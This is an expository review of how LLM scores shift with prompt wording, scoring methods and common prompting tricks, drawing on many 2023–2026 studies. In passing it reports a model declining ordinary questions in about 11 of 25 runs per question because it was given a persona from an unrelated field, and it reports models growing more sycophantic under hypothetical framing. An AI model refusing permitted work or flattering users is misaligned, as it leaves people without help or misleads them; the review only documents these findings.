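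Some papers calculate the gap by choosing the best and worst wording separately for each question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues found for Llama-2-70B-chat in 2024. Faghih and colleagues describe that work as comparing paraphrases of each individual request. In the table, this method gives 80% for the best case and 40% for the worst, a 40-point gap, even though the ordinary spread is zero.

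**Rank correlation.** Researchers who compare models want to know whether different wordings put them in the same order. For two wordings, they can count the pairs of models that both wordings put in the same order (P) and the pairs that the wordings put in opposite orders (Q). Without ties, Kendall's τ is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For m wordings and n models, Kendall's W is

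W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of these sums. If two wordings rank three models identically, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W = 12 × 8/(4 × 24) = 1. If the rankings are opposite, every sum is 4 and W = 0. Neither measure takes account of the size of the differences. Two models that are a tenth of a point apart can keep swapping places, and a bad wording can cost every model 20 points without changing their order.

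**Sensitivity and consistency.** Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification tasks. For each input, they average the model's predictions over all wordings, which gives a probability p(c) for each class c. With C classes, the sensitivity is the normalized entropy

S = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C.

Sensitivity is 0 if the model always picks the same class and 1 if it picks all classes equally often. For message 1, the model picks B half the time and D half the time, so the sensitivity is ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. Message 2 also scores 0.5, message 4 scores 0.75, and the other two score 0, so the average over the five messages is 0.35.

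This calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer can run it on messages that nobody has labelled. Errica and colleagues did something similar with questions that a Llama model had to sort by type. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, and the instructions did not say where dates belonged. After they added a sentence saying that dates counted as numbers, correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300 (ten questions in 30 wordings each). They wrote the new sentence in response to those questions, so this was not a held-out test, but it shows how a developer can use high sensitivity scores to find a rule missing from the prompt.

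Their other measure, consistency, compares two inputs that belong to the same class. If their averaged predictions are p and q, the consistency is

1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

Consistency is 0 for messages 3 and 4, whose predictions don't overlap, and 1 for messages 1 and 2. Errica and colleagues suggest that if a class has high consistency and nonzero sensitivity, rewordings probably cause similar mistakes throughout the class, so tuning the prompt should help. Messages 1 and 2 in the table are a counterexample. No wording gets both right, but their consistency is still 1 because the formula does not include which wording led to which answer.

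**PromptSensiScore.** For each question, Zhuo and colleagues compare every pair of wordings and calculate how often one gives a correct answer and the other a wrong one. PromptSensiScore is the average over all questions. For open-ended tasks, they use the difference between two quality scores instead. Four of message 1's six pairs disagree, so it scores 0.67, as does message 2. The other messages score 0, which makes the average 0.27. They generally regard a model as robust if its score is below 0.1.

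Message 4 scores 0 because the model is wrong every time, even though it gives three different answers. A low score can therefore mean that the model fails consistently. In a programming test of two models from 2024, Llama-3-70B had a lower sensitivity score than GPT-4o (0.07 against 0.15), but it also solved fewer problems (71% against 80%). Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved some hard problems under certain prompts, while Llama tended to fail them under every prompt.

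**POSIX.** The index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose uses the probabilities behind the answers. If a model gives answers y₁ to y_N to N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, its sensitivity on them is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |ln(P(yⱼ | xᵢ)/P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|,

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in answer yⱼ. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. Suppose two prompts both produce the one-token answer B, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. Then ψ = |ln(0.6/0.9)| ≈ 0.41, although the answer is the same. POSIX also responds to changes between one wrong answer and another, and it works for free text.

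However, the index requires 420 comparisons per question when there are 21 prompts. Researchers also need the probability of a given answer under every prompt, which they often cannot get for commercial models. And the index can be raised by two answers that mean the same thing but have very different probabilities because they use different words.

Measured prompt sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of variant. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7B had a POSIX of 1.12 when Chatterjee and colleagues changed the template, but only 0.16 when they paraphrased the prompt and 0.08 when they added spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect. A single figure for a model's prompt sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret unless the kind of variant is also reported.

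None of these measures can find systematic errors on its own. If the model had put message 4 in returns under every wording, that message would have had the same sensitivity and PromptSensiScore as message 5, which the model always gets right. A developer who improves only these numbers could produce a model that makes the same mistakes more consistently.

### The early large experiments

Before 2023, most researchers reported results for a single prompt format and assumed the choice made little difference. Sclar and colleagues tested that assumption with a program called FormatSpread. It treats a prompt format as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The program generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style, and uses rules to exclude combinations people would be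 unlikely to write.

Testing 320 formats on 2,500 examples would take 800,000 answers. FormatSpread instead sets a limit on the number of answers and uses half of them to find the best format and half to find the worst. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. After s correct and f wrong answers, this is a Beta(α + s, β + f) distribution, where α and β reflect what the researcher expected beforehand. In each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value (or the lowest, when looking for the worst format) on a small batch of new examples, and updates that format's distribution. Formats with few tests have wide distributions, so they still get chosen sometimes, but the program soon stops testing those that are clearly average. With 40,000 answers, or 5% of the full test, its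 estimate was within 2 points of the true spread.

Sclar and colleagues tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, but on one task the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, varied by 76 points. In another case, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88, but those numbers come from 320 formats per task rather than ten, so they don't show that the larger model was more sensitive. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much of such gaps comes from the way researchers score answers.

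Sclar and colleagues also found reason to doubt that a developer can perfect a prompt's layout one edit at a time. They made two successive small edits to a format and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened in about 33% of cases, the same as if the three scores had been in random order, so one helpful edit was no sign that the next would help.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested instruction wording on a larger scale, using 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under a paraphrase of it. In 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases whose model rankings had a negative τ. However, 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs, and the most extreme of so many is likely to show strong disagreement. Kendall's W is better evidence because it measures agreement across all the paraphrases. It was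 between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones. Wording therefore affected rankings a great deal on the simple tasks and less on the harder ones.

"State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation" argues that the best way to summarize a model's scores across prompts depends on the purpose. A developer who will use one fixed prompt can look at the model's best score, if it holds up on new examples, while a company presenting a new model should report the average over many prompts. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged only 17%. For products that need both a high best score and consistent results, the paper multiplies the best score by 1 minus the gap between best and average, which gives Falcon 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.32.

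Both experiments mostly changed one aspect of the prompt at a time. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five in combination: 13 phrasings, six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six orders of the options, and prompts with or without five worked examples. This produced 6,552 versions of each of 7,800 multiple-choice questions, and over 250 million answers were collected from five small open models.

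The accuracy of one of these models, OLMoE, ranged from 1% to 99% on a test of common sense. One of the six orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that tends to pick the first option could score close to 100% without understanding the questions. The range therefore does not show that OLMoE's common sense depends on punctuation. When Habba and colleagues averaged over everything except the phrasing, the best and worst phrasings for Mistral differed by 8 points. Worked examples made the models less sensitive, but ranges of more than 20 points remained in several tests. Models also got some questions wrong in every version, and these are good candidates for systematic errors.

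### What a useful report contains

A report on a model or a new prompt should show the distribution of results across several wordings, with repeated runs of each to separate the effect of wording from chance. Faghih and colleagues ran each of seven wordings of every question five times with four models. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Only the difference, roughly 11 percentage points, is evidence that wording matters. The researchers found a clear difference of this kind in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test.

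The distribution over questions also matters because it shows what users can rely on. Faghih and colleagues estimate, for each question, the share A of wordings under which a model answers correctly. They average 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ over the questions to get the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds, and Aᵏ to get the chance that all of them do. They use a corrected version for small sets of wordings. For the customer-service table, the corrected version gives a 73% chance that at least one of two different wordings succeeds and a 47% chance that both do.

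Two models with nearly the same average can differ considerably on these measures. On MMLU, the average scores of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were within 0.1 points. But Llama 3 8B was 10 points more likely to be right under all five wordings, and 9 points less likely to be right under at least one. The older model would therefore be better for a product that has to give every customer the right answer the first time, and the newer one would be better where a program can check the answers and try again.

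If researchers publish the result for every question, wording and run, readers can calculate whichever of these measures they need. They can also see which questions the model gets wrong every time.

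## Rewording experiments: how sensitive recent models are, and how much is scoring error

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that rigid scoring rules produced much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. If a scoring program accepts only "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. A new prompt can therefore change the score by changing the format of the answer, even when the model chooses the same option.

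### How much depends on scoring

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Four were small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model took six tests under 12 templates, which varied the wording, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. On multiple-choice tests, the conventional scoring program took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. On most of the other tests, it extracted an answer from the model's reply and compared it with the correct answer. The researchers also used a model judge, a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right.

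On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, which fell to 0.5 points with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, so the models ranked in nearly the same order across templates. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. Under the worst template, the option probabilities were apparently almost unrelated to the answer the model would have written, which is a fault in the measurement.

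The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 for all seven models, but that partly reflects the wide gap between the commercial models and the small ones, which a change of template rarely reverses. A model judge is not always necessary. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave almost the same correlation as the judge (0.96).

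*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing option probabilities can also give steadier scores than letting the model write an answer and requiring an exact match. The study tested eight small open models on 52 tasks. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across prompt formats was about 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 points with probabilities. The two papers used different templates and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither scoring method is reliably steady.

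The scoring method whose results change least under rewording is not necessarily the most informative. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* points out that the correct option can remain the most probable of those listed even when the text the model writes changes considerably. Products use the written text, so if a company's software accepts only a single letter, a correct answer in a full sentence is a real failure for that company, though it is weak evidence about what the model knows.

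### Stable averages and unstable answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* also reports a check by human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. Correctness was identical across the templates for 73% of the questions, including questions answered incorrectly every time. The paper takes this as evidence that templates have little effect, but the template changed correctness on the other 27%, even with people doing the scoring. On GPQA Diamond, correctness was identical for only 52% of the questions, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the models always picked the most probable token.

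Both results can be true, as ARC-Challenge shows. The annotators found that Gemma 2's correctness varied on 14% of the questions, which would be about 164 of the 1,172 in the full test set. If the model gets each of these right half the time, independently of the others, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(164 × ¼) ≈ 6.4, or 0.55 percentage points. That is close to the 0.5 points measured with the judge, so the average varied about as much as it would if the unstable answers flipped at random and cancelled out.

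Gemma 2 gets about 10% of the questions wrong under a typical template. Under the same assumptions, 7 of those 10 percentage points come from unstable questions, and Gemma 2 would get half of those right with a different template. A developer who collected the failures and reworded the prompt without adding any information would therefore appear to fix about 35% of them. The new prompt would cause just as many errors on other questions, but the developer would see them only by rerunning the whole test.

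Average accuracy is enough for ranking models on a large test or estimating how many of a million documents mention a topic, but someone who asks a medical question once needs that particular answer to be right. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

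### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues at Meta, covers newer models than *Flaw or Artifact?*. It includes Claude Opus 4.5, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers changed questions from existing tests in four ways and checked samples to confirm that the correct answer stayed the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

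| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones. The table supports this for typos, which lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. But stray characters lowered the two commercial models' scores much less than the open models' scores. Paraphrases lowered most models' scores by less than a point, but GPT-4o wrote them and may have made some questions clearer. GPT-5 is an unexplained exception, and more reasoning might have helped it.

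The models only had to give the letter of an option, so these losses can't come from differences in wording between the reply and the reference answer. Some of the loss from stray characters could still come from replies in an unexpected format. The figures may also be slightly too high because they use the worst result in each group.

A single change to the questions altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though some of these reorderings may only have swapped models with nearly equal scores. Writing out its reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly less sensitive to wording. Under three harmful changes to words, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points without the reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

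Seleznyov and colleagues found a clearer advantage for large models when they changed only the prompt's layout. On ten tasks, the gap between the best and worst format averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen2.5 7B. On some tasks, the two large models still had gaps of 8 to 10 points.

### Reworded medical cases

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, nine of them trained further on medical text. They started from 200 exam-style medical questions and kept 1,761 rewordings that passed checks by several language models and a clinician. Depending on the model and test, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct.

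The researchers compared option probabilities, the method that *Flaw or Artifact?* criticises. But the options, their order and the final cue for an answer were the same in every wording, so a mismatch between the template and the scoring program is an unlikely explanation. A more likely complication is that they ran compressed versions of the models, which store the weights less precisely. At full precision, the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right with some wordings and wrong with others fell from 20% to 12% on one of the two tests, but stayed the same on the other.

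Medical training didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to rewording. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes, while expanding an abbreviation usually had little effect. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) similarly reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own words. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), both physicians and models judged the rewritten messages. In one example, four models, including GPT-4o, stopped recommending a visit when a rewrite made the patient sound less certain, but the majority view among the physicians stayed the same.

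In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported that the product ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 60 cases from that work to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the style of the case description and the form of the answer while keeping the medical facts the same.

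| Case description | Form of answer | Accuracy on 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The figures for emergencies rest on only four cases. The model judges had assigned every free-text answer scored as too low in urgency to the category "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The four answer letters can't express such conditional advice, which appeared in 60% of all free-text answers. The two judges also disagreed on 11.5% of answers to the cases written in a patient's style.

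An earlier experiment by the same group had the opposite result. In an asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in all runs when they could write freely. A model judge therefore doesn't settle the scoring dispute. It works well when there is a short correct answer, but it can introduce its own errors when it has to turn detailed advice into a category. The models also produced a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. The exact percentages may not apply to the stronger models released since this work.

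### Alignment evaluations and open-ended tasks

A five-day exploratory project in mid-2026 tested 14 models on 26 variations of seven alignment evaluation prompts, which check whether a model behaves as people want it to. The prompts covered honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful or false claims, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The results were mostly inconsistent. Neither larger changes to the prompt nor weaker models were reliably associated with larger effects.

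On sycophancy, however, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic, and the effect was larger in less capable models. This rewording arguably changes the meaning of the request, since people also answer hypothetical questions differently. The project used only two or three prompts per test, so its results can show that wording sometimes affects such evaluations, but not how often.

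Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied open-ended tasks on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions, such as requests for code or stories, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score across their 11 versions had a lower standard deviation. The best-fitting line was

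average = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

and it accounted for 70% of the variance in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and suggest that quality and stability have shared causes in the wording of a prompt.

There is a simpler explanation. Three of their five rewriting methods add irrelevant text, vagueness or typos, which could easily make answers worse. Suppose that these methods produce six of the 11 versions, that each of the six loses d points, and that the other five score 93.6. The average is then 93.6 − 6d/11 and the standard deviation is d√30/11. Combining the two gives

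average = 93.6 − 1.095 × standard deviation,

which is almost the line that they found. Real scores don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows that damaged variants alone could produce the pattern. An instruction whose answers suffer more from the damage will have both a lower average and a larger spread. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a prompt steadier will make its answers better.

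Xie and colleagues tested that idea more directly with a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six kinds of task. On code, it fell from 13.0 to 7.7, while the average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2. On creative writing, it fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average score also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. The average for health questions fell by less. Some of the added stability probably comes from narrowing the request. In one example, the program changed a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses QuickSort, a particular sorting method, which leaves the model fewer choices.

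### Methods that reduce sensitivity

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on the same models and tasks. The most successful was batch calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It averages each answer's log probability over a batch of inputs, then subtracts that average from the answer's log probability on each input. Suppose a prompt format makes a model favour "yes", with averages of −0.2 for yes and −1.8 for no. An input that scores −0.5 for yes and −0.9 for no then has corrected scores of −0.3 and +0.9, so the answer changes from yes to no.

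Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight small models and reduced the gap between the best and worst format on six. But it assumes that the answers are fairly evenly distributed. In a test where 90% of the correct answers were the same, its performance fell more than that of the other methods because it treated a justified preference for that answer as a bias. It also needs probabilities that some commercial services do not provide.

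Another approach is to run several templates and combine the results. Averaging the probabilities made four of the eight models steadier but reduced accuracy, since one bad template can distort the average. A majority vote is less affected by a bad template and needs only the models' answers, not their probabilities. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average gap between formats from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for both. The developer also has to pay for each extra run.

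Training can address sensitivity by changing a model's weights. The obvious method is to train on many versions of each prompt, but Seleznyov and colleagues found that this raised accuracy without making most models more consistent across versions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others. It also found that the best template often differed from question to question. These differences accounted for 54% of the variability on average, so choosing a single template could not have removed most of the variability.

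The thesis traces part of the problem to conflicts during training. For each example, training computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. For 57% of the weights in a small Llama model, at least two versions of a prompt produced adjustments in opposite directions. The proposed method discards the smallest adjustments, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three versions produce adjustments of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6 to a weight, ordinary averaging gives +0.1, while the proposed method gives +0.45.

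Compared with the other training methods, this roughly halved the variance per question on two models with at most about a billion weights. The advantage disappeared on two models with 8 billion weights, which were trained with LoRA instead of full training. So the method has not yet worked at a size most companies would use.

### Errors that every wording shares

Reducing sensitivity makes a model's answers to different wordings agree more often, but they can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose we take a majority vote over nine wordings of a question, and each wording has the same independent chance of getting the right answer. If that chance is 60%, the vote is right 73% of the time. If it is 40%, the vote is right 27% of the time, and if it is zero, the vote is always wrong. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right, but not on those it usually gets wrong, where it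 can lower accuracy. If a test contains similar numbers of both, the answers become more consistent but accuracy barely changes, as happened with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.

Training for consistency can have the same effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* examined six questions that a model had answered very differently depending on the template. After training with the new method, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

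Batch calibration is a partial exception. It uses the model's answers to other inputs, which a vote on a single question lacks, so it can correct a preference for "yes" that all the wordings share. It can't supply a missing fact or a company's own rule.

The tissue-image tests in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* are an especially clear example of a system answering consistently without understanding. The system that was most stable under rewording scored about as well when the researchers removed the image or substituted one from a different case. It apparently relied on the text of the questions, and comparing its answers across wordings would not have revealed this.

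## Controlled trials of common prompting advice

Prompting guides recommend many phrases that add nothing to the task, such as "please", a threat, an offer of money or "you are a world-class expert". The rewording experiments suggest that any of these will change some answers. A controlled trial runs the same questions with and without a phrase to test whether it makes more answers correct. In 2025, a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published four Prompting Science Reports on the most popular advice.

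### Politeness, commands and formatting

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature zero. The baseline prompt began "What is the correct answer to this question" and ended with an instruction on how to format the answer. The second prompt left out the format instruction. The third began "Please answer the following question", and the fourth began "I order you to answer the following question".

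Politeness had no consistent effect. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in most runs was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please" than with the command. For GPT-4o, the share was 4 points higher with the command, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wording had large effects on individual questions. Adding "please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. If the runs are independent, the standard error of such a gap is at most 7 points, so chance should produce about one gap of 20 points or more among 198 questions, but the researchers list 20 gaps of at least 22 points. The gains and losses largely cancelled out across questions. Nobody has found a way to predict which questions a phrase will help, and testing it on a question requires already knowing the answer.

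Other trials of tone are consistent with this. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, but it used only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three other models on 1,446 questions. Rudeness lowered accuracy in a few humanities tests, but the effect mostly disappeared in the average over subjects. Kumar and Dobariya then ran a larger study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), in which GPT-4o scored 88.2% with very rude prompts and 88.5% with very polite ones.

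In that larger study, tone appeared to change the length of answers by up to 44%, but the prompts also differed in content. The neutral prompt asked for "the single letter" of the correct option, and the rude one told the model not to give any extra text. These instructions, rather than the tone, may explain some of the difference in length.

### Right once, usually or always

Meincke and colleagues used three standards for passing a question: a correct answer in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change to the baseline prompt affected the share of questions GPT-4o passed.

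| Change to the prompt | All 100 runs | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | −8.6 | −5.6 | −1.5 |
| "Please" | −7.1 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| "I order you" | −7.1 | −6.1 | +2.0 |

Removing the format instruction clearly hurt performance under the strictest standard but made no detectable difference under the most lenient one. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, losing 12.1 points under the strictest standard and gaining 1.5 under the most lenient. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they usually got right. But its removal may not fully explain the drop, because the polite and commanding prompts did about as badly and, according to the report, changed only the opening sentence.

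An invented example shows how much the standard for passing a question can affect which prompt looks better. Suppose that with prompt A a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and never the other 40, while with prompt B it answers every question correctly in 60% of runs. Both prompts have an average accuracy of 60%. If a question passes with at least one right answer in 100 runs, prompt B passes all 100 questions and prompt A passes 60. If it needs at least 51 right answers, B passes about 97 and A still passes 60. If every run must be right, B passes none and A still passes 60. As with the two Llama models on MMLU, the better choice depends on whether a program can check the answers.

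The choice of standard also affects the report's claim that neither model significantly beat random guessing under the strictest standard. Meincke and colleagues compared the models' scores with 25%, the expected score from guessing once per question. Someone who guessed afresh on each attempt would almost never answer a question correctly 100 times in a row. GPT-4o did so on about 30% of the questions, so it outperformed guessing by more than the comparison suggests.

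### Step-by-step reasoning, and why advice ages

The second Wharton report examines the request to reason step by step. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" improved results on many tests, though often by less than a prompt written for the specific task. Writing out the steps helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next token.

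Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes reasoning as having moved from a prompting problem to a training problem. One method is to reward a model when its reasoning ends in a correct answer, which makes it likely to write out steps without being asked. Asking for steps is then mostly redundant.

Stricter instructions can become harmful. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 100 school mathematics problems. The strict prompt asked for step-by-step work, told the model it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it not to use outside common sense.

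| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% |

On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.4% with the simple request and 94.0% with each of the other two prompts. In one problem, a phone was "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With the simple request, GPT-5 calculated the older phone's age as two years, as the problem's author intended. With the prompt that banned common sense, it added twice the younger phone's age to that age and got three.

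This is weak evidence. Khan ran each prompt only once per problem, so the strict rules' lead on GPT-4o comes from four problems. Khan also identifies the GPT-5 version by a date ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the simple request still helped GPT-5 slightly. But the mechanism is plausible, since a rule written to prevent an error has only downsides once a model no longer makes that error. Anthropic's advice to delete old requests for self-checking is based on similar reasoning.

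### Threats and payments

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. The third Wharton report, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Gemini Flash models and the reasoning model o4-mini. It compared a plain baseline prompt with eight additions, including threats to punch the model or kick a puppy and offers of a $1,000 or $1 trillion tip. Each model answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 25 times per prompt.

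Five of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on GPQA were statistically significant, and the effects were generally small. For example, the prompt "This is very important to my career!" changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 4 points. On the engineering questions, ten of 40 comparisons were significant.

Two additions had larger effects. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered the Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of answering. A story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar reward raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same questions by almost 10 points. That prompt also told the model that it was an expert and should complete the task fully, so the reward may have had nothing to do with the gain. No other model showed a similar improvement.

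The report again found large swings on single questions, from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 35. These are less convincing than the swings in the first report, because some could have arisen by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two equally good prompts run 25 times each will differ by 36 points or more in 1% to 2% of comparisons. Testing eight additions on 198 questions makes 1,584 comparisons for each model on GPQA alone.

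### Expert personas

The fourth Wharton report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested personas, which are instructions to answer as a certain kind of person. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all suggested them in their documentation. The report tried eight expert personas, such as a physicist or a lawyer, and three ignorant ones (a layperson, a young child and a toddler) on six models from OpenAI and Google. The models answered the GPQA questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, 25 times per prompt.

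No expert persona significantly improved any model's score on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. At the usual 5% threshold, 66 comparisons should produce one or two false gains by chance. On MMLU-Pro, five expert personas raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, including a gain of 8.9 points from the engineer persona, but none significantly helped the other five models. Ignorant personas often lowered accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given a persona from an unrelated field, declined to answer in about 11 of 25 runs per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

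Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined an expert role with a request for step-by-step reasoning on 20 models that had no special training in reasoning. The largest gain they report is 44 points, on a multiple-choice algebra test called AQuA-RAT, which has five options per question. Gemma 3 12B went from 23% to 67%.

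Scoring probably explains much of that gain. Without the role, Gemma did little better than guessing on AQuA-RAT, yet it solved about 86% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the role added only about a point there. The scoring program took the first text in a reply that looked like an answer, a method that is much more error-prone when answers are single letters than when they are numbers. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Khan and colleagues also used the role that had scored best with GPT-4o mini on the same test. GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% on the algebra problems when it chose its own role, compared with 80.3% when given the plain question.

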